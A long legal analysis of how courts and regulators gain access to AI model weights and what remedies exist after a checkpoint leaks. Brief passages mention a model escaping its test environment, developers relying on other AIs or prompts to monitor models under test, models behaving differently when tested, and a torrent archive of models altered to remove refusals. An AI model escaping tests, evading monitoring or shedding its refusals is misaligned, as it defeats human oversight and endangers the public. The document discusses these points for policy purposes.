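Statutes protect the confidentiality of material that a company gives an investigator. Section 21 of the FTC Act bars the agency from showing outsiders material it obtained by compulsion unless the producer consents, with exceptions for Congress and for other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. An FTC employee who discloses such material without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for any federal employee to disclose a trade secret without legal authority, and offenders also lose their jobs.

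California has a comparable rule for its subpoenas. Under section 11183 of the California Government Code, an officer who discloses confidential business information obtained by subpoena commits a misdemeanor and can no longer hold office. The exceptions include reports to the head of the department and testimony in court.

These laws are harsher than most protective orders, which rely on a judge to punish violations. But they target officials who disclose information. If hackers copied a checkpoint from an agency's server, no official would have "divulged" it, so the criminal penalties would probably not apply. None of these laws specifies how an agency must store a file that large or valuable.

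The Freedom of Information Act also requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone else. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test, six to three, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store received from the federal food stamp program. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

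Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, commercial information is confidential for purposes of FOIA's Exemption 4 if its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A developer that guards its weights easily meets the first condition. The Supreme Court did not decide whether information remains exempt without an assurance, so a careful developer would get one in writing before sending anything. Section 21 of the FTC Act goes further by exempting material that companies turn over in an FTC investigation, whether or not it is a trade secret. FOIA doesn't apply to the states, each of which has its own public records law. If a coalition of 42 attorneys general all held the file, 42 sets of exemptions could apply.

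Agencies can avoid much of this risk by testing the model on the developer's servers. The Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If officials send prompts to a checkpoint on those servers, the agency obtains the answers and writes a report, but it never has the weights.

### Evidence from someone else's lawsuit

An official can also ask for evidence that a private plaintiff has already obtained, and the protective orders in private cases provide for such demands. Under the Northern District's template and the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* in the writers' suits, a party that receives a subpoena or court order from other litigation must promptly tell the company that produced the material, and must tell whoever issued the demand that a protective order applies. If the producing company quickly asks the other court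 for protection, the recipient does not hand over the material until that court decides. The producing company pays for seeking that protection, and neither order authorizes anyone to disobey the other court. According to a footnote in the template, these steps are meant to give the company a chance to protect its interests there.

Both clauses apply to a subpoena "issued in other litigation", but Alabama issued its subpoena to OpenAI before filing any lawsuit. If an attorney general sent the same demand to a law firm representing novelists, the firm could argue that it had no duty to warn OpenAI. A cautious firm would warn the company anyway, because handing over the files voluntarily would violate the rest of the order. The clause in the authors' order also refers only to "a Party", which the order doesn't define to include experts. The template defines the term to include experts and outside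 lawyers, but not vendors such as the company that stores the lawyers' files. An order that covers weights should require anyone who holds the material to give notice of any government demand, unless the law forbids revealing it.

Later litigants can also ask the judge who issued the original order to modify it. The Ninth Circuit made this fairly easy in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003). Foltz had sued her insurer and settled, and people with similar claims against the company wanted the evidence she had gathered. The court strongly favored such access because it avoids repeating the same discovery. The newcomer must show that the material is relevant to the second case and generally discoverable there. The first judge then weighs the producing company's reliance on the order, which counts for less if the order was a blanket one. The second court decides what the newcomer may use.

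A state can also ask a court to modify a protective order in someone else's case. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1980), New York was suing the association for antitrust violations and wanted evidence that chiropractors had gathered in a private suit in Chicago. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court there, held that the judge should have modified the protective order to let the state have the evidence.

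Confidential settlements and protective orders had kept evidence about dangerous cars from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, so in 2016 it recommended that parties include an exception in them allowing disclosure of safety information to the agency. Neither of the orders discussed here has a comparable exception. A plaintiff's expert who discovered in the inspection room that a model could escape its test environment would need permission from the judge or the developer to tell a regulator. An exception for test results and incident records would be reasonable, but it should exclude the weights, because an agency can learn about the danger without them.

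### Grand juries

The conflict is sharper when the demand comes from a grand jury, the group of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence and decides whether to bring charges. In April 2026, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing the chat logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). On June 1, the same office filed a civil *Complaint* (2026) in state court against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. One office can therefore be both plaintiff and criminal investigator, with different powers in each role.

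Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a civil protective order can keep evidence from a federal grand jury:

- The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits hold that the grand jury's subpoena always prevails.
- The First and Third Circuits presume that it prevails, but let the company show exceptional circumstances.
- The Second Circuit generally enforces the protective order unless the judge should not have granted it or the government shows a compelling need. It developed this rule in *Martindell v. ITT* (1979) and later applied it to grand jury subpoenas.

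The Second Circuit reasons that people will not testify or settle civil cases if prosecutors can read everything they produce. The Fourth Circuit objects that a civil judge should not be able to obstruct a criminal investigation, and that a witness who fears prosecution can refuse to testify under the Fifth Amendment. OpenAI and Anthropic could not rely on that protection, because corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege.

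The split matters for AI companies because many are based in California, in the Ninth Circuit, while the largest group of copyright cases against OpenAI is in New York, in the Second Circuit. A document could be fairly safe from prosecutors in one circuit but exposed in the other.

A judge therefore cannot promise a developer that a copy of its weights will stay inside one lawsuit. The developer can reduce the risk by giving the plaintiffs access to a hosted model, as the previous section describes, so that their lawyers have no checkpoint that anyone could subpoena. Prosecutors could still demand the weights from the developer, but the developer would then know about the demand and could object.

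### Testing before release in the United States

In the three roles described so far, officials mostly act after something has gone wrong, but evaluators want to see a model earlier. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their major new models before and after release. Anthropic said in 2025 that its American and British government testers had worked with versions of its systems ranging from fully protected to unprotected. The novelists' expert wanted roughly the same access, and the testers found serious weaknesses without taking the weights away.

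An executive order in June 2026 called for a broader "voluntary framework" under which the government could see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework's legal basis is consent, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains why companies may doubt that they can refuse. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it restored access to them on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

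The government could have access to a model without possessing its weights, and the executive order does not settle which it would get. The details would be in the framework, which the administration was still refusing to release in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would apply to any weights a company handed over, but the rules on storage, copying and deletion would depend on the agreement the company signed. A developer should insist on terms at least as specific as those in a source code protocol.

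### The European Commission's powers

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Its enforcement powers over them began on August 2, 2026.

The European Commission would normally start with Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets it demand the technical documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can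 challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Whether Article 92 of the EU AI Act reaches weights is uncertain. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, and source code is only an example of what it includes. But the drafters mentioned weights explicitly elsewhere, which weakens the case that Article 92 covers them. Annex VII lets the bodies that certify some high-risk systems see a trained model's "relevant parameters", and only after other ways of checking have failed. Article 53 mentions weights in its exemption for open-source models. Article 92 also refers to access, which the Commission could have on the developer's own servers. Under the 2024 text, the Commission has a good argument for examining weights in place but a weak one for demanding a copy.

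Article 78 supports this reading. It requires officials to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and delete it once they no longer need it. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code. This security duty goes further than the American protective orders, although "adequate" is about as hard to enforce as "all due precautions". The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it, so European officials cannot promise that the information will stay in the EU either.

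### The routes compared

| Route | Legal basis | What officials may see | Where copies sit | Who answers for a leak | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suing the developer | State or federal discovery rules | Relevant evidence, including weights if the judge is persuaded | Wherever the judge's order allows | Anyone who violates the order, through contempt | It can object, but must obey the judge |
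| Investigating it | Subpoena and civil investigative demand laws | Anything reasonably relevant; weights not excluded | On the agency's systems, unless it agrees to inspect | Officials who disclose secrets, under criminal law | Until a court enforces the demand |
| Using another case's evidence | Subpoena, or a change to the protective order | Whatever the private plaintiff received | With the plaintiff's lawyers and then the official | Both recipients, each under different rules | It can object in court, if it learns in time |
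| Testing before release, US | Voluntary agreement | The model; access to weights unclear | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement and federal secrecy laws | Yes on paper, with some risk of retaliation |
| Testing, EU | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, the model and source code; weights arguable | With the Commission or its experts, if they take any | Officials bound by secrecy, and the EU if it breaks the law | Only by risking a fine or winning in court |

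A developer has little chance of compensation after a leak from any government. A company can seldom sue an American government for damages without that government's consent. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), however, the Supreme Court recognized that the government can owe compensation if it deliberately discloses a trade secret that it promised by statute to keep confidential. Monsanto had given the data at issue to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. A theft by hackers is different because the government would not have decided to take anything.

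### Whether officials should hold a copy

Officials have good reason to want to examine models themselves rather than rely on a company's account. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under strict control, and that it learned about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them. A regulator that can only read reports cannot check whether such methods work.

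Government experts can also test for dangers that private experts cannot. For example, only people with a security clearance can judge whether a model's advice about nuclear weapons is accurate, because the correct answers are classified. Regulators also act for people who have not been harmed yet, so they have a reason to look for such dangers that a copyright plaintiff's expert does not.

Testers with direct access to a model's weights can do more than prompt it. They can train away its refusals to see what a thief could do with it, or examine its internal activity for signs that it behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Both tests require the weights to be on a machine the testers can use, but the government does not have to own that machine.

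The strongest evidence against letting governments hold copies of model weights comes from the National Security Agency, which had far better security than any consumer protection office. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the agency. Other attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England. Like a checkpoint, a hacking tool works for whoever has it. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw EternalBlue exploited, so careful users could protect themselves, but a developer has no equivalent way to disable a stolen model.

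As with plaintiffs' firms, the risk of a leak depends as much on how many governments hold a copy as on how competent they are. If each of the 42 states in the June coalition held a checkpoint, at the same illustrative 1% annual risk of losing it, the chance that at least one would lose its copy within a year would be about 34%. Alabama's instructions about DVDs are no reason to think 1% is too high. A government may also want to use a powerful model itself, and a company that gave a regulator a copy would struggle to know whether the military or a spy agency was using it too.

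Defenders of government copies can answer that some federal facilities are safer than a developer's. RAND thought developers would need help from security agencies to stop the most determined foreign hackers, so a classified laboratory might be a better place to test a dangerous model than the developer's own data center. That argument supports giving a copy to one well-guarded federal site, but not to the attorney general's office in Montgomery.

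Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for inspecting a system directly without taking possession of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can walk through the plant and read its records. An AI regulator could similarly place staff at a developer. The staff could choose the checkpoint, run their own tests on it and compare its hash with the developer's deployment records. State attorneys general could then ask them for the results.

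Officials might still need a copy if the developer was collapsing, or if they had evidence that it was tampering with its models. A judge could then order the developer to send one encrypted copy to a federal facility and give the key to someone who does not work there.

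## What a court can do after a copy escapes

Suppose a judge gives a plaintiff's expert a copy of a checkpoint, and a month later the file turns up on a public download network. Protective orders have a clause for leaks, but lawyers wrote it with misdirected documents in mind. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* and the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* in the writers' suits against OpenAI word this clause almost identically. A recipient who learns that it has disclosed protected material to the wrong person must immediately notify the owner in writing, use its "best efforts" to retrieve every unauthorized copy, tell whoever received the material about the order's terms, and ask them to sign an agreement to obey it.

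### Retrieving a file from a download network

The clause works well when a lawyer emails a document to the wrong firm. The other firm deletes the email, confirms the deletion, and signs the undertaking because its lawyers want to stay on good terms with the court.

A network such as BitTorrent has no central host to send a removal request to. The software splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the pieces also uploads them to others, so the file stays available as long as somebody keeps sharing it. Anyone with a short link based on the file's hash can find the people sharing it.

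Notifying the developer is still worthwhile, because it can warn the authorities, ask websites to remove links, and check whether the same person has access to anything else. But the notice clause does not clearly cover theft by hackers, so an order for weights should require notice as soon as the firm suspects a theft.

Retrieving the copies is close to hopeless. The network shows the internet addresses of people currently sharing the file, but not their names, and it doesn't show people who downloaded the file and disconnected. The developer could subpoena internet providers for the names behind the addresses, a few at a time, while the number of copies grew.

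Some groups preserve models deliberately. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the PyTorch AI software, describes a members-only BitTorrent archive that held 33 models, about 936 gigabytes, on November 30, 2026. Someone had altered 23 of them to remove their refusals. Members earn credit for sharing files, at four times the basic rate if theirs is the only copy left. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to models that "can never be taken down". Both sites concentrate on openly released models, and the promise of permanence is marketing. But the same methods would preserve a stolen checkpoint, and if deletions left only one copy on LibreAGI, the member sharing it would earn more credit.

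The firm could post the order beside the download link. Few downloaders would heed it, but the notice would have some legal value because a court can generally act only against outsiders who knew of its order. An anonymous downloader has no reason to sign the undertaking, which would require giving a name.

### Punishing the people the order binds

If a copy has escaped, the developer can ask the judge to punish whoever broke the order. The most convenient tool is Rule 37(b), which the news publishers have invoked against OpenAI over its deleted chat logs. It lets a judge bar evidence, treat disputed facts as proven, dismiss the case, or make a party or its lawyers pay the legal costs their violation caused. Judges reserve the harshest penalties for willful misconduct or bad faith.

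Appeals courts disagree about whether Rule 37(b), which penalizes disobeying an order "to provide or permit discovery", covers protective orders. In *Lipscher v. LRP Publications* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit held that a Rule 26(c) protective order is not such an order. The Ninth Circuit has repeatedly held the opposite, notably in *Westinghouse v. Newman & Holtzinger* (1993). The Fifth Circuit also applied the rule in *Smith & Fuller v. Cooper Tire* (2012), upholding sanctions against lawyers who had inadvertently disclosed protected documents at a conference.

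The Eleventh Circuit has the better reading of the text, since a protective order mostly restricts what people do with discovery. The Ninth Circuit relies on a 1970 note in which the rulemakers wanted Rule 37(b) to enforce discovery orders comprehensively and mentioned Rule 26(c) as a source of them. They may have meant only the part of Rule 26(c) that lets a judge order discovery when denying a protective order. Still, the Ninth Circuit has a practical point, since a company often hands over its secrets only because the protective order exists.

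The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because any judge can use contempt. Civil contempt compensates the victim or pressures someone into obeying, if necessary by jailing them until they do. It doesn't require bad intent, but the victim needs clear and convincing evidence that the person violated an unambiguous order. Criminal contempt punishes a willful violation and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Contempt also suits an independent expert better, since Rule 37(b) mainly covers parties and their lawyers. The writers' order includes a warning that anyone it covers could face contempt for a willful violation. But a judge cannot use jail to force an expert to return a file that thousands of strangers already have, because that is impossible.

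Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an award of nearly $1 million in legal fees under that power, though judges normally have to find bad faith first. Appeals courts scrutinize these penalties. In a 2023 Fifth Circuit opinion, Judge Don Willett found merit in many of the objections a company and three individuals had raised to their fines and injunctions for violating a protective order.

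### Proving who leaked it

All these powers require the developer to show that a particular person broke the order. Suppose five plaintiffs' firms hold identical copies of a checkpoint and one copy leaks. Without other evidence, the chance that any given firm was responsible is one in five, or less if the leak could have come from the developer's own staff. That would not meet even the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not.

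The writers' order gives OpenAI little help after a leak. The plaintiffs' lawyers must keep a log of the experts and staff who receive protected material, but OpenAI can see it only at the end of the litigation, and only if it shows the judge good cause. The lawyers also hold the signed non-disclosure agreements until the expert testifies or the case ends. These rules protect the identity of consultants, which is reasonable for documents. For a checkpoint, the judge could have a neutral person hold the log from the start and open it if the file leaked.

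A judge can order discovery into the leak itself, including documents and sworn testimony. Two cases from outside AI show that this discovery can reveal a lot and still leave much in doubt.

### Apple's license terms at Samsung

In the patent lawsuit between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, wrote a report that discussed Apple's confidential licenses with companies including Nokia and Ericsson. A junior associate at Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was supposed to black out the terms but missed some. On March 24, 2012, the firm put the report on a file-sharing site and emailed instructions for downloading it to more than 90 Samsung employees. The site came down within ten days, but more than 200 people eventually received the report without authorization.

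Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed these events in his *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014). The same associate noticed the missed redaction in December 2012 and told a senior associate and a partner. The senior associate asked a Samsung lawyer to delete the copy he had just received, but the firm did not tell Apple or Nokia and did not look for other copies. Two weeks later, it sent Samsung a corrected report, along with an email chain that showed where to find the secret terms in the old one. The corrected version still revealed terms of the Ericsson license.

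The leak came to light through Nokia. Its executive Paul Melin swore that during license negotiations in June 2013, Samsung's Seungho Ahn had recited the terms of Apple's license with Nokia. According to Melin, Ahn said that he had learned the terms from his lawyers and that "all information leaks". Ahn replied that he had been quoting an estimate based on public information and pretending to be more certain than he was. Quinn Emanuel told Nokia about the disclosure on July 16, more than two weeks after Nokia had gone to court. Samsung did not tell Apple's lawyers until August 1, more than 16 months after the first email.

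Grewal reviewed more than 20,000 pages of documents in private, along with 5,500 pages of declarations and over 50 hours of testimony. He held that a person can violate a protective order without meaning to, and that in the Ninth Circuit he could punish the violations under Rule 37(b). He found that the careless system that had let the report reach hundreds of people deserved sanctions, as did the firm's failure to warn Apple when it found out, but he declined to penalize the missed redaction, which he considered an ordinary mistake.

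But Grewal was not persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations. According to an uncontradicted sworn statement, Ericsson itself had told Samsung the Ericsson terms. Grewal thought each of Samsung's explanations for the Nokia figures was shaky, but together they left too much doubt for him to find that Samsung had used the report. Apple and Nokia had asked for much harsher penalties, including a ten-year ban on the firm representing Nokia's opponents. Grewal called most of the proposals "ludicrously overbroad". He limited the sanctions to legal costs and his public findings, and required the parties to follow new procedures to prevent a repeat.

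In June 2014, the magistrate judge ordered Samsung and Quinn Emanuel to pay Nokia $1,145,027.95 and Apple $893,825.77, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015). By June 2015, the dispute over the leak spanned nearly 1,000 docket entries. Quinn Emanuel had also disclosed the same Apple information in a separate trade case. According to the US International Trade Commission (2016), a partner discovered one of those disclosures and stopped it, but told neither Apple nor the Commission.

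Grewal's approach encourages lawyers to admit a mistake quickly, because he punished the failure to report it rather than the mistake itself. That makes sense for a license, where the first mistake may do little damage if the firm recovers the document the same day. With a checkpoint, the first mistake could do nearly all the damage, so a judge who orders a party to produce a copy should treat poor storage as a violation in itself. Grewal's opinion offers some support for this, since he held Samsung responsible for its willful failure to set up adequate safeguards.

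### The Zyprexa documents

The Quinn Emanuel leak began as an accident, but the leak in the lawsuits over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug made by Eli Lilly, was deliberate. About 30,000 people claimed that the company had not adequately warned them that the drug could cause obesity and diabetes. One of their experts, Dr. David Egilman, had signed an agreement to obey the protective order and received about half a million documents, which he thought the public should see.

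The order allowed compliance with subpoenas from other courts if the recipient warned Lilly and gave it a reasonable chance to object. *New York Times* reporter Alex Berenson put Egilman in touch with James Gottstein, a lawyer and patients' advocate in Alaska. Gottstein joined an unrelated guardianship case there and, within hours, issued a subpoena for Egilman's documents on Zyprexa, burying the drug's name among 14 others. Egilman faxed a copy to Lilly's general counsel. Gottstein then issued a second subpoena with an earlier deadline, and Egilman told nobody about it. He began sending the documents on December 12, 2006.

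Gottstein immediately passed the documents, mostly on DVDs, to 15 people, including Berenson and congressional staff. He later testified that he had wanted to make it "impossible to get them back". On December 15, a court official ordered him to return the documents, but he didn't. The *Times* began publishing front-page articles two days later. On December 18, a judge issued a restraining order, and Gottstein then asked the recipients to return their copies.

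Nine of the 15 recipients returned the documents. Some of the others and members of a patients' group called MindFreedom worked to spread them further. On Christmas Day, MindFreedom's director emailed members a download link and said the group was counting on many courts being closed. In January 2007, Judge Jack Weinstein, who presided over the litigation, extended a temporary injunction to five websites.

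Weinstein's final ruling in February, the *Memorandum, Final Judgment, Order & Injunction*, was much narrower. It permanently barred Egilman and Gottstein from spreading the documents, along with six people who had received copies and not returned them. Weinstein left out the recipients who had complied. He also left out Berenson, whose conduct he called "reprehensible", and the *Times*, because Lilly had not asked for an order against them. He excluded a Senate aide out of respect for another branch of government.

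Weinstein also released all the websites from the injunction. He reasoned that stopping five of the internet's millions of sites would hardly reduce the risk to Lilly, so it would be a "fruitless exercise" of the court's power. He also did not want to restrict a major medium of free speech without good reason, and preferred to target the people who had shown they would ignore the court.

Gottstein appealed. In *Eli Lilly & Co. v. James B. Gottstein* (2010), Judge Richard Cudahy wrote for the Second Circuit that the subpoenas were a sham. Gottstein had never signed the protective order, but he had helped Egilman violate it, so the court could order him to stop. Otherwise, Cudahy reasoned, anyone with secret documents could pass them to an outsider and deal with the damages later. In the *Statement of Jim Gottstein Regarding 2nd Circuit Decision on the Zyprexa Papers* (2010), Gottstein said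 he believed he had acted properly but had not explained himself well enough to the trial court.

When Egilman settled in 2007, Eli Lilly (2007) announced that he had admitted violating the order. He paid $100,000, which Lilly said it would give to charity, according to the trade magazine MM+M. Egilman later wrote that he paid to avoid a possible jail sentence and still thought secrecy agreements hid important health information. His view gained some support when Lilly agreed to plead guilty to illegally marketing Zyprexa, with a $515 million fine and $100 million in forfeited assets (US Department of Justice, 2009).

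The courts identified the leaker within days, he had signed the order, and nine recipients returned their copies, but the documents stayed in circulation. A developer whose checkpoint leaked would rarely have such favorable facts.

### Strangers and hosts abroad

Cudahy applied the principle in Federal Rule 65(d)(2) that an injunction binds the parties, their agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone in "active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of it. He accepted that a court cannot enjoin "the entire universe of potential violators".

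The writers' order appears to reach further, since it applies to "all other interested persons with actual or constructive notice." That wording probably could not bind an unconnected stranger who finds a checkpoint online, even if the order is posted next to the link. Weinstein ordered some recipients to return documents without finding that they had conspired with Egilman. But those recipients had received the documents from his partner in the scheme, or through that partner's circle, and knew about the court's orders. A person who downloads a file from thousands of anonymous sharers is much further removed.

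A court also has difficulty ordering a website that hosts the file to remove it. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a couple won an injunction against the people who had defamed them on a complaints website, but the site refused to remove the posts. The Seventh Circuit held that the site operators' inaction did not count as helping the posters violate the injunction. The developer would have to sue the host and show that it had broken the law itself.

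The First Amendment also protects some recipients of stolen information. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone secretly recorded a phone call between two teachers' union negotiators, and a radio host broadcast the tape. The Supreme Court ruled for the host because he had played no part in the illegal recording and the call concerned a public issue. The same reasoning would protect a newspaper that published leaked memos about a dangerous model, but it is much weaker for someone who posts the model itself. The Court expressly left open whether the result would be the same for "trade secrets or domestic gossip".

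A closer comparison is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a hacker magazine posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld a ban on posting the program or linking to it because the law targeted what the program did. A court could apply the same reasoning to weights, which are valuable mainly for what they do when run. But the ban bound the defendants, and other people kept sharing the program.

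Foreign hosting is another obstacle. An American court can order a defendant within its jurisdiction to remove a file from a foreign server, but if the only person who can remove it lives abroad and has no American ties, the developer has to ask a court there for help. In a Canadian trade secret case, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order in 2017 requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then declared the order unenforceable in the United States. A foreign court might treat an American order about a leaked model the same way.

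American courts have a stronger remedy for a leak that has not yet spread. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, order the seizure of property such as a laptop or drive without warning its owner. The developer has to identify the person, show that the person has the secret, and explain why an ordinary order would not work. Seizure could stop an expert who is carrying the checkpoint on a drive, but it would not stop a checkpoint that is already being shared by torrent.

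### What happened to leaked weights

Several AI models have leaked outside litigation, and no court order appears to have recovered one. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and making images. Its image model soon circulated as a torrent, and hobbyists built their own models on it. NovelAI announced the breach and kept operating. It does not appear to have publicly identified the intruders or recovered the file.

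Meta announced its first LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Another person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. By March 10, a programmer had released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

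Meta continued to approve researchers and sent copyright notices to websites. GitHub removed a program that made the download easier, but Meta could not withdraw the copies people already had. No one appears to have publicly identified the leaker. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking how the leak happened. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a license that allowed most commercial use. The leak had weakened any argument for keeping the older models restricted, though it may not have caused Meta's decision to release Llama 2 this way.

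The Mistral leak most resembles what could happen in a lawsuit, because the company had given the model to a trusted outside recipient. On January 28, 2024, an anonymous account posted a compressed model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral sold only through an interface. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. By then, users had copied it widely. They later converted the compressed files into a format suited to further training and built new models from them.

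Mistral did not try to get the file taken down. Mensch jokingly suggested on the download page that the uploader consider giving credit. The company could be relaxed because the model was old and it had better ones on the way. A developer that lost its newest model would have much more to fear, but there is little reason to think a sterner response would have recovered any copies.

No AI company appears to have announced the theft or leak of a frontier checkpoint in 2025 or 2026. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because a company may not know about a theft or may not want to announce it. In a recent case involving other secrets, a California jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026 for copying documents about the company's AI chips and data centers. According to prosecutors, he pasted material into a notes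 app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files to avoid detection. He had done most of the copying by the spring of 2023, almost three years before the verdict.

In the other case, on March 31, 2026, Anthropic released a version of its coding tool, Claude Code, that accidentally included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the source code. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. In response to Anthropic's copyright notice, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, including many unrelated to the leak, and Anthropic withdrew most of the notice. Programmers had meanwhile begun rewriting the tool in other languages. GitHub, an American company, cooperated within about a day, but the code was still available elsewhere. Copyright notices may also be less effective against leaked weights, since it is unclear whether copyright protects them.

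### Marking each copy

Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as watermarked but did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. In a lawsuit, a developer could use watermarks to trace a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy.

The developer might shift a million of the model's weights up or down by a tiny amount, following a secret random list unique to each recipient. If a copy leaked, the developer would subtract the original weights from the leaked ones, flip the sign of each difference where a recipient's list called for a downward shift, and average the results. The average would be about the size of the shift for the recipient whose copy leaked and close to zero for anyone else.

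The mark can survive changes to the weights. Suppose a thief trains the model further, and the typical change to each weight is 100 times the size of the nudge. If those changes are unrelated to the secret list, averaging over a million weights reduces their effect by a factor of 1,000, the square root of a million. The remaining noise is a tenth of the nudge, so the mark is still ten standard deviations above chance. Compressing the weights adds mostly random errors, which averaging also reduces.

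Two recipients could try to hide their marks by averaging their copies. Each mark would survive at half strength, still five standard deviations above chance in this example, and would implicate both recipients. A thief could also reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, which would scramble the positions of the marked weights. The developer could undo that by matching the units to those in its original model. The surest way to remove the mark is to train a new model on the stolen one's answers, but that costs more and usually produces a weaker model.

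If the developer marks the copies and keeps the secret lists itself, a plaintiff could accuse it of planting a mark. Before sending any copies, the developer should give the lists to a neutral expert, who would supervise the marking and later run the comparison. The developer should also mark its own internal copies, so that nobody blames a plaintiff for a leak by one of the developer's employees. Marking a copy changes its hash, which will no longer match that of the checkpoint the developer served to customers. The expert would have to record a separate hash for each marked copy and test that the copies perform like the original.

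Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy that leaked. If that copy belongs to a firm where ten people could open the file, the developer still needs access logs and testimony to find the leaker. If a hacker took it from the firm's server, the mark shows where the theft happened but not who did it. Knowing the location may be enough to sanction the firm for careless storage.

### Who has reason to fear a sanction

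The threat of sanctions works best on lawyers. A lawyer who breaks a protective order can lose clients and the trust of judges, and can face professional discipline. Grewal counted his public findings as part of the penalty for Quinn Emanuel, and for a prominent firm they may have hurt more than the monetary sanction. Experts have less to lose in court but may never get expert work again. Marks and logs strengthen the threat, because people are more careful with a file that someone can trace to them.

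The threat of punishment is weaker against someone who believes the leak is right. Egilman knew he had signed the order and went ahead anyway. An expert who concluded that a company was hiding a dangerous model might do the same. An exception in the order for safety warnings to regulators would make that less likely.

Money is also a poor substitute for the secret. A $2 million award would matter to a large firm, but it is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent to train a model. In theory, a judge could use civil contempt to order compensation for the whole loss, but few plaintiffs' firms or professors could pay it. A developer could ask for insurance or a bond before handing over a copy, but a requirement large enough to cover the loss would shut out almost every plaintiff.

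None of this deters an outside intruder who never agreed to the order. A criminal in the United States risks prosecution under computer crime and trade secret laws, but a hacker working for a foreign government is usually out of prosecutors' reach. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies, and none of them has stood trial. A government hacker would also have little reason to post the checkpoint on a public network. If a state used the model secretly on its own computers, the developer might never learn that a copy existed, and no one would ask the judge for a sanction.

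## Whether a leaked checkpoint keeps any legal protection

If one law firm's copy of a checkpoint leaks, a few words that differ between the California and New York orders determine whether the other firms in the case must keep protecting any copies they still hold.

### When publication ends the order's protection

Both orders stop protecting information that becomes public after the receiving party gets it. The Northern District of California's model order lifts protection only if the information becomes public through "publication not involving a violation of this Order". The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* in the New York writers' suits omits that condition and stops protecting anything that "becomes part of the public domain", however it got there.

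If an expert for one group of authors posts OpenAI's checkpoint on a download network, the leak involves a violation of the model protective order, so every firm must still keep its own copy secure. This requirement applies even when strangers are already running the model at home, and it stops plaintiffs from benefiting from their own side's leak.

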